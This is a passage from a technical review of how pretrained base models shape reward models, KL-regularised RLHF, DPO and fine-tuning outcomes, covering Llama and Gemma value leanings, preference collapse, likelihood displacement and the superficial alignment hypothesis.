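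Another likely case involves words for some minority groups. Both the "Love" and the "Freedom" model gave these words very low scores as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in unsafe, rejected answers in the preference data, and that training therefore lowers their scores in every context.

### Llama, Gemma and two kinds of value

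Differences between seeds have no particular direction, but model families such as Llama and Gemma could differ consistently because they come from different companies with different corpora. The 2025 paper behind the "Love" and "Freedom" example gave only weak evidence for this. On its own, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how reward models ranked tokens. But when Christian and colleagues also considered each model's developer, size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard, leaderboard position explained nearly everything, and the effect of the base model fell short of the usual significance threshold. The factors were hard to separate because the three highest-placed models in the sample were all built on Gemma.

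In a narrower test for their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, score words related to agency and communion. In psychology, agency concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability") and communion concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Researchers have compiled and validated lists of words for each. The models scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half of them variations on the "greatest thing" question and half asking for the worst thing.

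For the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which is a medium-sized effect, and the two families still overlap a great deal. Across the whole vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, they included, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

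The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. Llama-based models ranked communion words higher as answers to "the worst thing", and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. A network that gave agency words high scores whatever the question would not show this reversal. A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less convincing results on this point. The difference between families reversed for words about care, as expected, but for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity it went the same way whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. A general tendency to score those words higher or lower would explain that equally well.

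### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the lean comes from the starting networks, it should appear in them before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split, including the reversal for negative prompts. The base models, which had not been fine-tuned, showed it too. This is the paper's best evidence that the lean comes from pretraining.

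They also compared the families without choosing any words in advance. They took the probability ratio that DPO uses as a reward and calculated it between two separate language models, which gives the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw ratio is dominated by junk. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a million under the other has a log ratio of 13.8, though neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

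½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores about 0.000007, while a word with a probability of 10% under one model and 50% under the other scores 0.48. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the measure recovered all ten.

When they applied it to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the token that most distinguished Llama was "Freedom". The token that most distinguished Gemma, apart from a formatting symbol, was "Love". They repeated the comparison for every pairing of Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

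### How much preference data it takes

The ten leaderboard models differ in training data and methods as well as in their starting networks. To isolate the effect of the starting network, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct with identical data and settings. They used Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score the full vocabulary.

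In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. It levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. The preference data moved the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "decision" lower.

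The amount of data mattered much more than its source. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That number does not apply to other networks. In an exploratory extension, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the other two did not shrink over more than 100,000 comparisons in the Skywork run, and if anything grew.

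Another pair of reward models, released by Yang and colleagues in 2024, still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method makes it hard to tell whether this means that even very large datasets fail to remove the lean. Yang and colleagues kept the original language model's last layer alongside the new one and penalised changes that would damage the network's ability to generate text. A method designed to preserve the starting network's abilities may well preserve its leanings too. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more targeted experiments. The "Love" and "Freedom" models come from the same series, so that example may show a larger contrast than standard training would produce.

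The controlled runs have other limits. Both models were small, and the researchers trained them with low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. This method may also help a starting network's leanings persist. The researchers used fixed random seeds, although Eisenstein's results suggest that a different seed could shift the rankings noticeably. And because the runs began from instruction-tuned models, they cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier fine-tuning. The other evidence addresses some of these limits. The leaderboard models come from five developers and range from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the split in the base models cannot come from fine-tuning.

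The restriction to one-word answers is more serious, because people seldom ask an assistant for one. Researchers can score every one-token answer in a vocabulary of 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, but they cannot score every possible paragraph. In a 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens and saw the same qualitative patterns. That is encouraging, but it does not show how a reward model would rank two pieces of careful advice to someone deciding whether to move away from their family. Agency and communion are also only two dimensions of value, and comparisons that close the gap on one dimension might leave it open on others that nobody has measured.

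Christian and colleagues report that Murthy and colleagues (2026), who followed how language models trade off values during RLHF, also found differences between base models. These differences were largest at the start and narrowed without disappearing.

Averaging an ensemble of reward models over seeds works because each run errs in its own direction, but it would not remove the lean towards agency that Llama-based models share. Mixing families might help, but the result would depend on which ones a developer included. Gemma and Qwen both lean towards communion, so an equal mix of Llama, Gemma and Qwen would probably lean that way too. Neither study tested such an ensemble.

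### Scoring answers from the same family

Starting networks also affect how reward models score full-length answers. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank them. (Tulu 3 is the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1.) Some of the eight models write better answers than others, so a high rank could reflect quality. To account for this, the researchers compared the reward models with each other. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so if those built on Qwen rank Qwen's answers higher than the others do, answer quality cannot explain the difference.

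Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own family higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues describe this preference as slight but statistically significant. It persisted when they compared only reward models with the same training data. The data also had an effect, as reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers generated by Tulu, favoured Tulu's answers more. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained network, so the difference between the two groups must come from later training.

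Research on language models prompted to act as judges, without a trained scoring layer, has produced mixed results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed almost no bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among models for their own text, but it cites an experiment with four open-weight model families in which judges that never saw their own output still favoured output from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

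Familiarity may explain part of this. Wataoka and colleagues (also reviewed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*) found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Christian and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models for single words. In eight of their ten models, more common English words scored higher as answers to the "greatest thing" question. Positive words tend to be common, but the effect remained in five models after the researchers allowed for that. They suggest that word probabilities may be carrying over from the base model into the reward.

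Developers have a reason to build the reward model from the same family as the language model it trains. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with reinforcement learning. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Good reward models built on Tulu, with training prompts similar to those used in the reinforcement learning, raised its average to about 60. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did better on the RewardBench 2 benchmark but raised Tulu's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Different families also split text into different tokens, which creates a technical problem when they are combined. If a developer builds both models from one network for these reasons, that network's leanings affect training twice, through the reward model's scores and through the reference model, which the KL penalty keeps the language model close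 to.

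## The penalty for departing from the starting model

The balance between the reward and the KL penalty determines how much of the reference model's prior over answers remains after reinforcement learning. In the ideal case, a short formula gives the exact result.

### Deriving the optimum

For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(y) its reward. The developer wants the highest possible value of

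average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y) / q(y)),

where both averages run over the answers that the trained model writes. The second average is the KL divergence from which the penalty takes its name.

Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from answer A to answer B. The total then changes in proportion to

[r(B) − β log(p(B) / q(B))] − [r(A) − β log(p(A) / q(A))].

If this is positive, the move is an improvement, and if it is negative, the opposite move is. At the optimum no move helps, so r(y) − β log(p(y) / q(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives

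p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. There is only one optimum: any other model falls short of the maximum by β times its own KL divergence from this one, according to an identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026).

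Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, the trained model then produces each text with the probability the reference model would give it, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

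Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) took up this reading in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treated reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as similar to prompting, since both condition the pretrained model's predictions, but they were unsure whether that is the best description of RLHF.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. The choice matters a great deal because lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises exp(r/β) to the tenth power, which has the same effect as counting every piece of evidence ten times.

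### Ninety to ten

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, while annotators prefer B 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, B's reward exceeds A's by ln(7/3), about 0.85. With the penalty weight β at 1, the odds of B over A rise from 1/9 to (1/9) × (7/3), about 0.26, so the trained model gives B only 21% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are multiplied by (7/3)¹⁰ instead, which raises them to about 530, and the model gives B 99.8% of the time.

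The first setting keeps the reference model's favourite on top against the wishes of most annotators. The second all but erases the answer that 30% of them preferred. A value in between, about 0.28, happens to reproduce the 70%, but it works only for this starting point:

| β | Reference gives B 10%, annotators prefer B 70% | Reference gives B 50%, annotators prefer B 70% | Reference gives B 10%, annotators evenly split |
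|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 70% | 10% |
| 0.28 | 70% | 95% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 10% |

The problem comes from treating the annotators' choices as evidence of a hidden fact. In Bayesian inference, repeated evidence that favours one hypothesis by 7 to 3 should eventually lead to near-certainty. But if 70% is the share of people who prefer one answer as a matter of taste, there is no hidden fact to become certain about.

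The last column shows what happens in a gap. When the rewards are equal, exp(r/β) is the same for both answers and cancels, so the reference model's 90:10 ratio survives at any β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that ties are common when a program checks the answers, because every correct solution gets the same score. In a near-tie, however, a small difference in reward can change the ratio greatly. With β at 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularisation, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^10, or about 22,000. Differences that small could easily come from the reward model's starting network rather than from anything annotators said.

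The formula for single answers also gives the total probability of an opinion, summed over all its wordings, if every wording receives the same reward.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argued that this bias is built into the method. Even a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly yields a language model with different preferences, unless β is 1 and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a minority's preference practically disappears. This can happen when β is small, as in the example, or when the reference model almost never gives one of the answers.

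Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by having Llama-2-7B and the older OPT-1.3B each generate two answers to every prompt, then comparing the probabilities of the two answers. The reference models very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1.

This does not show that the reference models held equally lopsided opinions. The researchers point out that a language model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers are generally less probable. If each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make an answer about a thousand times less likely, regardless of its content. A better test would add up the probabilities of all the answers that express each opinion.

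Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence would not remove the reference model's preference. The f-divergences are a family of measures of the distance between two distributions. Xiao and colleagues showed that with any of them, the optimum is still the reference probability multiplied by some function of the reward. With f-divergences other than KL, the trained model fails to match people's preferences even when β is 1 and the reference model is evenly split.

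Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the choice does matter, and that a suitable divergence helps reasoning models keep a variety of solutions. The two claims are compatible because Li and colleagues want to preserve alternatives the model could already produce, whereas Xiao and colleagues want the proportions to match those among people. A penalty could preserve the 90:10 split exactly and still leave the 70% unsatisfied.

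### Matching people's preferences

Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that would make the trained model's probabilities match the reward model's preferences. They proved that the penalty must be log p(y), with no reference model and no β, plus at most terms that don't change the optimum. Subtracting log p(y) from the reward encourages the model to spread out its answers. The optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y)), so in the example the model gives B exactly 70% of the time.

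In practice, models trained with the plain version of this "preference matching" produced gibberish. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. One of Llama-2-7B's outputs repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model that has never seen such strings may not score them low enough to rule them all out. In standard RLHF, the reference model rules them out.

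Xiao and colleagues then reintroduced the reference model in a smaller role. The new penalty applies to text that the reference model gives a probability above some threshold, and the usual KL penalty applies below it. They measured how far each language model's preferences between pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%).

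The 29% reduction for Llama comes from the setting where standard RLHF did worst. At a β of 0.1, the new method's best result was 1.33, against 1.53 for standard RLHF, a reduction of 13%. The method also had side effects in the run with the 29% reduction. Llama's answers were 254 tokens long, against 108 under standard RLHF, and their entropy, a measure of diversity, was lower, even though the new penalty is meant to encourage diversity.

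Using the reference model to decide what counts as normal text also reintroduces some of its prior. A minority view that the reference model hardly ever expresses may fall below the threshold, where the old bias still operates. Because training targets the reward model's preferences, it also passes on any leanings that the reward model took from its own starting network.

Matching is not always desirable either. Xiao and colleagues aim for it only on questions without a single correct answer. If 30% of annotators chose the wrong date, nobody would want an assistant to give that date 30% of the time. A developer who uses preference matching has to decide which disagreements reflect people's values and which come from errors.

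GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different correction, which raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. Making two equally good answers equally likely in the 90:10 case means adding β × ln 9 to B's reward, or about 2.2 when β is 1. In their experiments, the correction increased diversity without lowering quality. It is designed to spread probability evenly over every answer that counts as good, rather than to match the reference model's proportions or the annotators'.

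### Training that stops short of the optimum

The formula describes the best possible model, and real training only moves towards it, so a developer who stops early gets a model closer to the reference than the formula predicts. Stopping early reduces the collapse but, as Xiao and colleagues note, cannot remove a bias in the target.

Training can also move a model further from the reference model than the formula prescribes, because a neural network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards that are simply right or wrong. When β is small, a network that reliably gives a few correct answers can score higher on the training objective than one that keeps the reference model's full range but makes more mistakes. The paper predicts that the network will collapse onto those few answers, even though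 the formula would have kept the correct answers in their original proportions.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because it averages over the answers that the trained model still gives. If the model in the example stops giving B almost entirely, the divergence is only about ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. If the divergence is instead averaged over the reference model's answers, it grows without limit as B disappears. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both measures in real training runs and reports that raising β sharply reduced the first, which training penalises, while the second fell much more slowly. In the mathematics experiments of *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy.

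### What DPO leaves open

DPO starts from the same formula, but its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in each recorded pair have changed relative to each other. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes this as having two probabilities to learn and one constraint. Suppose the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's should become four times what it was under the reference model. Training can achieve this by doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected answer's, or by reducing them to a tenth and a fortieth of their reference values, respectively.

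In the second case, the lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can give probability to an answer that the reference model never gives, even when its implicit rewards are almost exactly right for every answer that the reference model does give. RLHF avoids this as long as the rewards are bounded, because the model generates fresh answers during training and the KL penalty applies to each one. Real language models give every string at least a tiny probability, so the result is idealised, but much the same can happen with answers too rare to appear in the data.

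Song and colleagues trained two sizes of the Pythia language model to summarise Reddit posts, once with DPO alone and once with DPO plus a KL penalty on freshly generated summaries. With the penalty, the smaller model's divergence from the reference model was 27.1 instead of 44.9, and the larger model's was 49.0 instead of 69.0. GPT-4 also rated the summaries from the models trained with the penalty more highly.

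In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) traced the problem to a part of the DPO loss that ought to cover all possible answers but in practice covers only the labelled ones. They proved that training with the full version multiplies the probabilities of all unlabelled answers by the same constant, provided an optimum exists, so those answers would keep their relative proportions from the reference model. Computing the full version is infeasible, so their practical method treats all unlabelled answers as a single group. This controls the group's total probability but not how the model divides it among the answers.

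### Where the lost probability goes

The network's shared parameters determine what the loss leaves open, because an update on one pair affects many other answers, as it does in a reward model. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers whose features are evenly spaced along a line, such as a short, a medium and a long summary. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. Suppose annotators compare only the short and medium summaries and prefer the medium one three times out of four. If the model's scores must also change evenly along the line, DPO with β at 1 moves the probabilities to 8% for the short summary, 23% for the medium and 69% for the long. The medium summary becomes less likely even though annotators preferred it, and the long summary becomes the most likely even though nobody judged it.

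People may want exactly that if they like longer summaries in general. It is the same kind of leap as the one from accuracy to deference in the two-weight example.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement", and show that the probability can shift to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The update moves the model in the direction that separates the two words. Since "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, the shared part largely cancels, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

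The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. The rates did not drop when the researchers trained only on the 5% of pairs whose answers the model represented as least similar.

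These cases are extreme, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless, since DPO has improved many models. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that displacement can even be a normal part of learning complex preferences, as the model spreads probability from a few likely answers over many acceptable ones. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down rejected answers concentrates probability on the answer that was already most likely. Where this happens, DPO strengthens the starting model's top answer even though nobody has endorsed it.

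The changes also reach prompts outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on held-out test prompts. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training on one pair raised the probability of answers with similar meanings, and with many pairs these spillovers interfered with each other. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for methods like DPO. One partial remedy, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews, is to alternate between DPO and collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers, so that annotators see some of the answers that have become more likely.

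### What the reference model's prior contains

The prior in Korbak and colleagues' formula, which they describe as a pretrained language model, in practice usually reflects supervised fine-tuning too. Razin and colleagues' safety experiments began from instruction-tuned models. Song and colleagues' reference model for summarization had been trained on summaries written by people, so its tendencies came partly from those writers and partly from Pythia's pretraining corpus. Because the formula takes q(y) as given, if a reference model favours A by 90 to 10, the formula can show how much of that preference will survive, but not whether it came from pretraining or from the example answers.

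Repeated rounds of training mix the sources further. If a developer uses the trained model from the 90:10 example as the new reference model and trains again with the same reward and β at 1, B's share rises from 21% to 38%. A third round done the same way raises it to 59%. The "prior" for a fourth round would then already include three rounds of annotators' preferences.

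## How much fine-tuning changes in a pretrained model

A reference model's prior over answers combines what it learned in pretraining with what later training added. To judge how much each contributes, we need to measure how much fine-tuning changes the model. Researchers have measured how much information fine-tuning adds, how much it changes behaviour, and how easily further training undoes the change. A change can be large by one of these measures and small by another. For example, an instruction to answer in French is only a few bytes long, but it changes every word of the output, and another few bytes reverse it.

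### How much information fine-tuning adds

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known claim that fine-tuning adds little. Under this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, the paper's term for later training, teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

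The researchers tested this by fine-tuning LLaMa 65B, a base model, on 1,000 supervised examples (about 750,000 tokens) and no preference data. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

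The test somewhat favoured LIMA. A second group of the paper's own authors wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and Zhou and colleagues admit that contact between the groups led to "certain shared priors". Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

A more serious problem is that people comparing chat answers may mostly be judging format, which is what fine-tuning teaches according to the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) reports fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples, and separately on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two models'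 answers with LIMA's own instructions, it chose the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's 0.24%. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on questions that require combining several facts.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more data. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". But one of their results supports the importance of pretraining. A base model that started ahead on a task stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning data.

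Nathan Lambert, whose textbook describes the standard methods, goes further and calls the hypothesis wrong in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, on his blog Interconnects. Developers can train a base model with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems and get a model that writes out long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of other reasoning tests. He prefers to describe post-training as "elicitation", meaning that it draws abilities out of the base model. That description is compatible with much of the ability having been there already, but Lambert rejects the idea that drawing it out changes only the style.

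Part of this dispute is about words, since nobody had said how much "knowledge" a model has if it needs 7,000 examples to use it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues replace the vague terms with a length in bits. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it. If the program may also use a model's weights θ, and the weights don't count towards its length, this becomes the conditional complexity C(T, δ | θ). The information that the model contains about the task is then

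C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model and a short one with it.

No algorithm can compute these lengths in general, so the researchers looked for short programs, each of which gives an upper bound. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained a small set of extra weights, and others contained examples for fine-tuning the model before using it. The researchers compressed the prompts and examples with the model itself, so a token to which the model gives probability one half takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. An example to which the model already gives high probability therefore takes few bits, so the amount of information in fine-tuning data depends on the prior of the model used to compress it.

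The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with only a minimal script. A 545-byte program raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and most of those bytes were the Python script that loads and runs the model. A 151-kilobyte program, about the size of one photograph, raised it to 78.4%. All three models reached their best performance at following precise instructions with little more than 1.25 megabytes.

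Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this framework to answer the critics. Because the definition includes a performance level, δ, it allows for good performance to take little adaptation and the last few points to take much more, which is what Raghavendra and colleagues saw. The answer works, but it also weakens the hypothesis, because any result short of perfection can count as support if one picks a suitable δ. The paper does not specify a length or a score that would count as superficial.

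The comparison of checkpoints is more informative. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, no program got a randomly initialised network above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained network reached 67.6%. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the score. Post-training therefore shortened the program needed to reach good performance that pretraining had already made possible. However, the post-training data of these models included the training sets for both main tests, which could explain some of the reduction in program length.

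The upper bounds can also be very loose. The smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best pretrained score on GSM8K only with a 6.2-gigabyte program, roughly a full copy of its weights. But those weights came from training on a dataset that compresses to about 4 megabytes, so a program that repeated the training would be over a thousand times shorter.

### Small changes with large effects

These lengths measure how much information it takes to select a behaviour, which has little to do with how much the behaviour matters. Fine-tuning can therefore reverse a stance even if it adds very little information. If half of a model's answers support a policy and half oppose it, one bit is enough to select either stance. If only one answer in a thousand opposes the policy, selecting opposition takes about ten bits. A few kilobytes hold a page or two of text, enough to tell a model to argue against everything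 it argued for before.

Prompts already show this on a small scale. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) borrows an experiment from psychology in which a speaker privately rates someone's cake from one to five stars, then must pick one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". A statistical model infers from many such choices how much weight the speaker gives to being informative, to being kind, and to appearing to strike a particular balance between the two.

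The researchers then told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI either to be informative or to make the listener feel good. These short instructions shifted the weights in the expected direction in all three families, and shifted them more than the same goals had shifted people's weights. On a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), the balance that people tried to project moved only from 0.37 to 0.49.

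### Which stage of training sets a model's stances

Unlike a prompt, which lasts for one conversation, fine-tuning affects every user. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when stances form during the fine-tuning of four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They used 550 value-laden questions from PRISM, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics. Each model answered every question five times at regular points in training. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two authors checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

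Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances early and substantially, and the direction depended on the data. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

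The datasets themselves had similar leanings. Among examples related to the 550 questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. People usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, without considering its views on immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned to avoid taking sides. If so, OpenAI's decisions about its own product became part of the prior of every model that others trained on those conversations.

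A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could reply that neutrality is a format. A base model can write a partisan essay or a balanced overview, and fine-tuning on WildChat trains it to write the overview. That may well be true, and it fits with how little information the change requires. But a change in format isn't necessarily small, since a user who asks whether to restrict immigration gets a different answer after fine-tuning.

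Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained these models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model) and PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. They report "minimal to no value drift", but their figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer, with the change for neutral answers in brackets.

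| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 (−0.05) | +0.07 (−0.13) | +0.11 (−0.10) |
| Immigration | +0.11 (−0.10) | +0.02 (−0.12) | +0.18 (−0.17) |
| Climate change | +0.20 (−0.18) | +0.01 (−0.10) | +0.27 (−0.24) |

A shift of 0.27 is larger than the 0.15 that the paper presents as an effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine cases, which looks like a consistent effect rather than noise. Preference training appears to have moved these stances less than WildChat did, but still moved some of them noticeably.

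Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to a low "value gap" in the preference data. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same stance but differ in length, tone or style. Stance is then like deference in the two-weight example.

To test this explanation, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. The results for the smaller Llama on immigration depended heavily on the algorithm:

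- **DPO** raised support by 0.53 when the data favoured support, which the model already leaned towards. When the data favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way, and opposition did not become its main stance.
- **SimPO** raised support by 0.15 when the data favoured it.
- **PPO** changed support by 0.00 in one version and −0.02 in the other.

Preference training can therefore reshape a model's values when the answers being compared express different values, but the stance left by supervised fine-tuning affects how much they change. In the PPO result, the KL penalty was strong enough that the model hardly changed, even though every relevant comparison favored the same stance. The model changed more with a smaller β, which weakens the penalty, as the formula for the optimum predicts. The near-zero change therefore reflects the β setting and isn't a fixed property of PPO.

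*Value Drifts* deliberately leaves aside what the base models contributed. Murthy and colleagues come closer to that question with the same politeness task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets with two algorithms, for eight combinations in all. Most of the change in the inferred weights came in the first quarter of preference training. Throughout, the Qwen models gave more weight to being informative than the Llama models did. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on being informative than training on HH-RLHF did, but the choice of dataset did not make the two families converge.

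The balance that the speaker tries to project was an exception. Under PPO, it ended up at about 0.7 in all four combinations, whereas under DPO it reached almost 1 in Qwen and stayed lower in Llama. The paper attributes the lasting differences to the "choice of base model and pretraining data", but the design can't establish this because their developers had already fine-tuned both starting models, and the differences could come from that fine-tuning. Two model families and a multiple-choice task about politeness are also a narrow basis for a general claim. Still, the pattern resembles what Christian and colleagues found in reward models.

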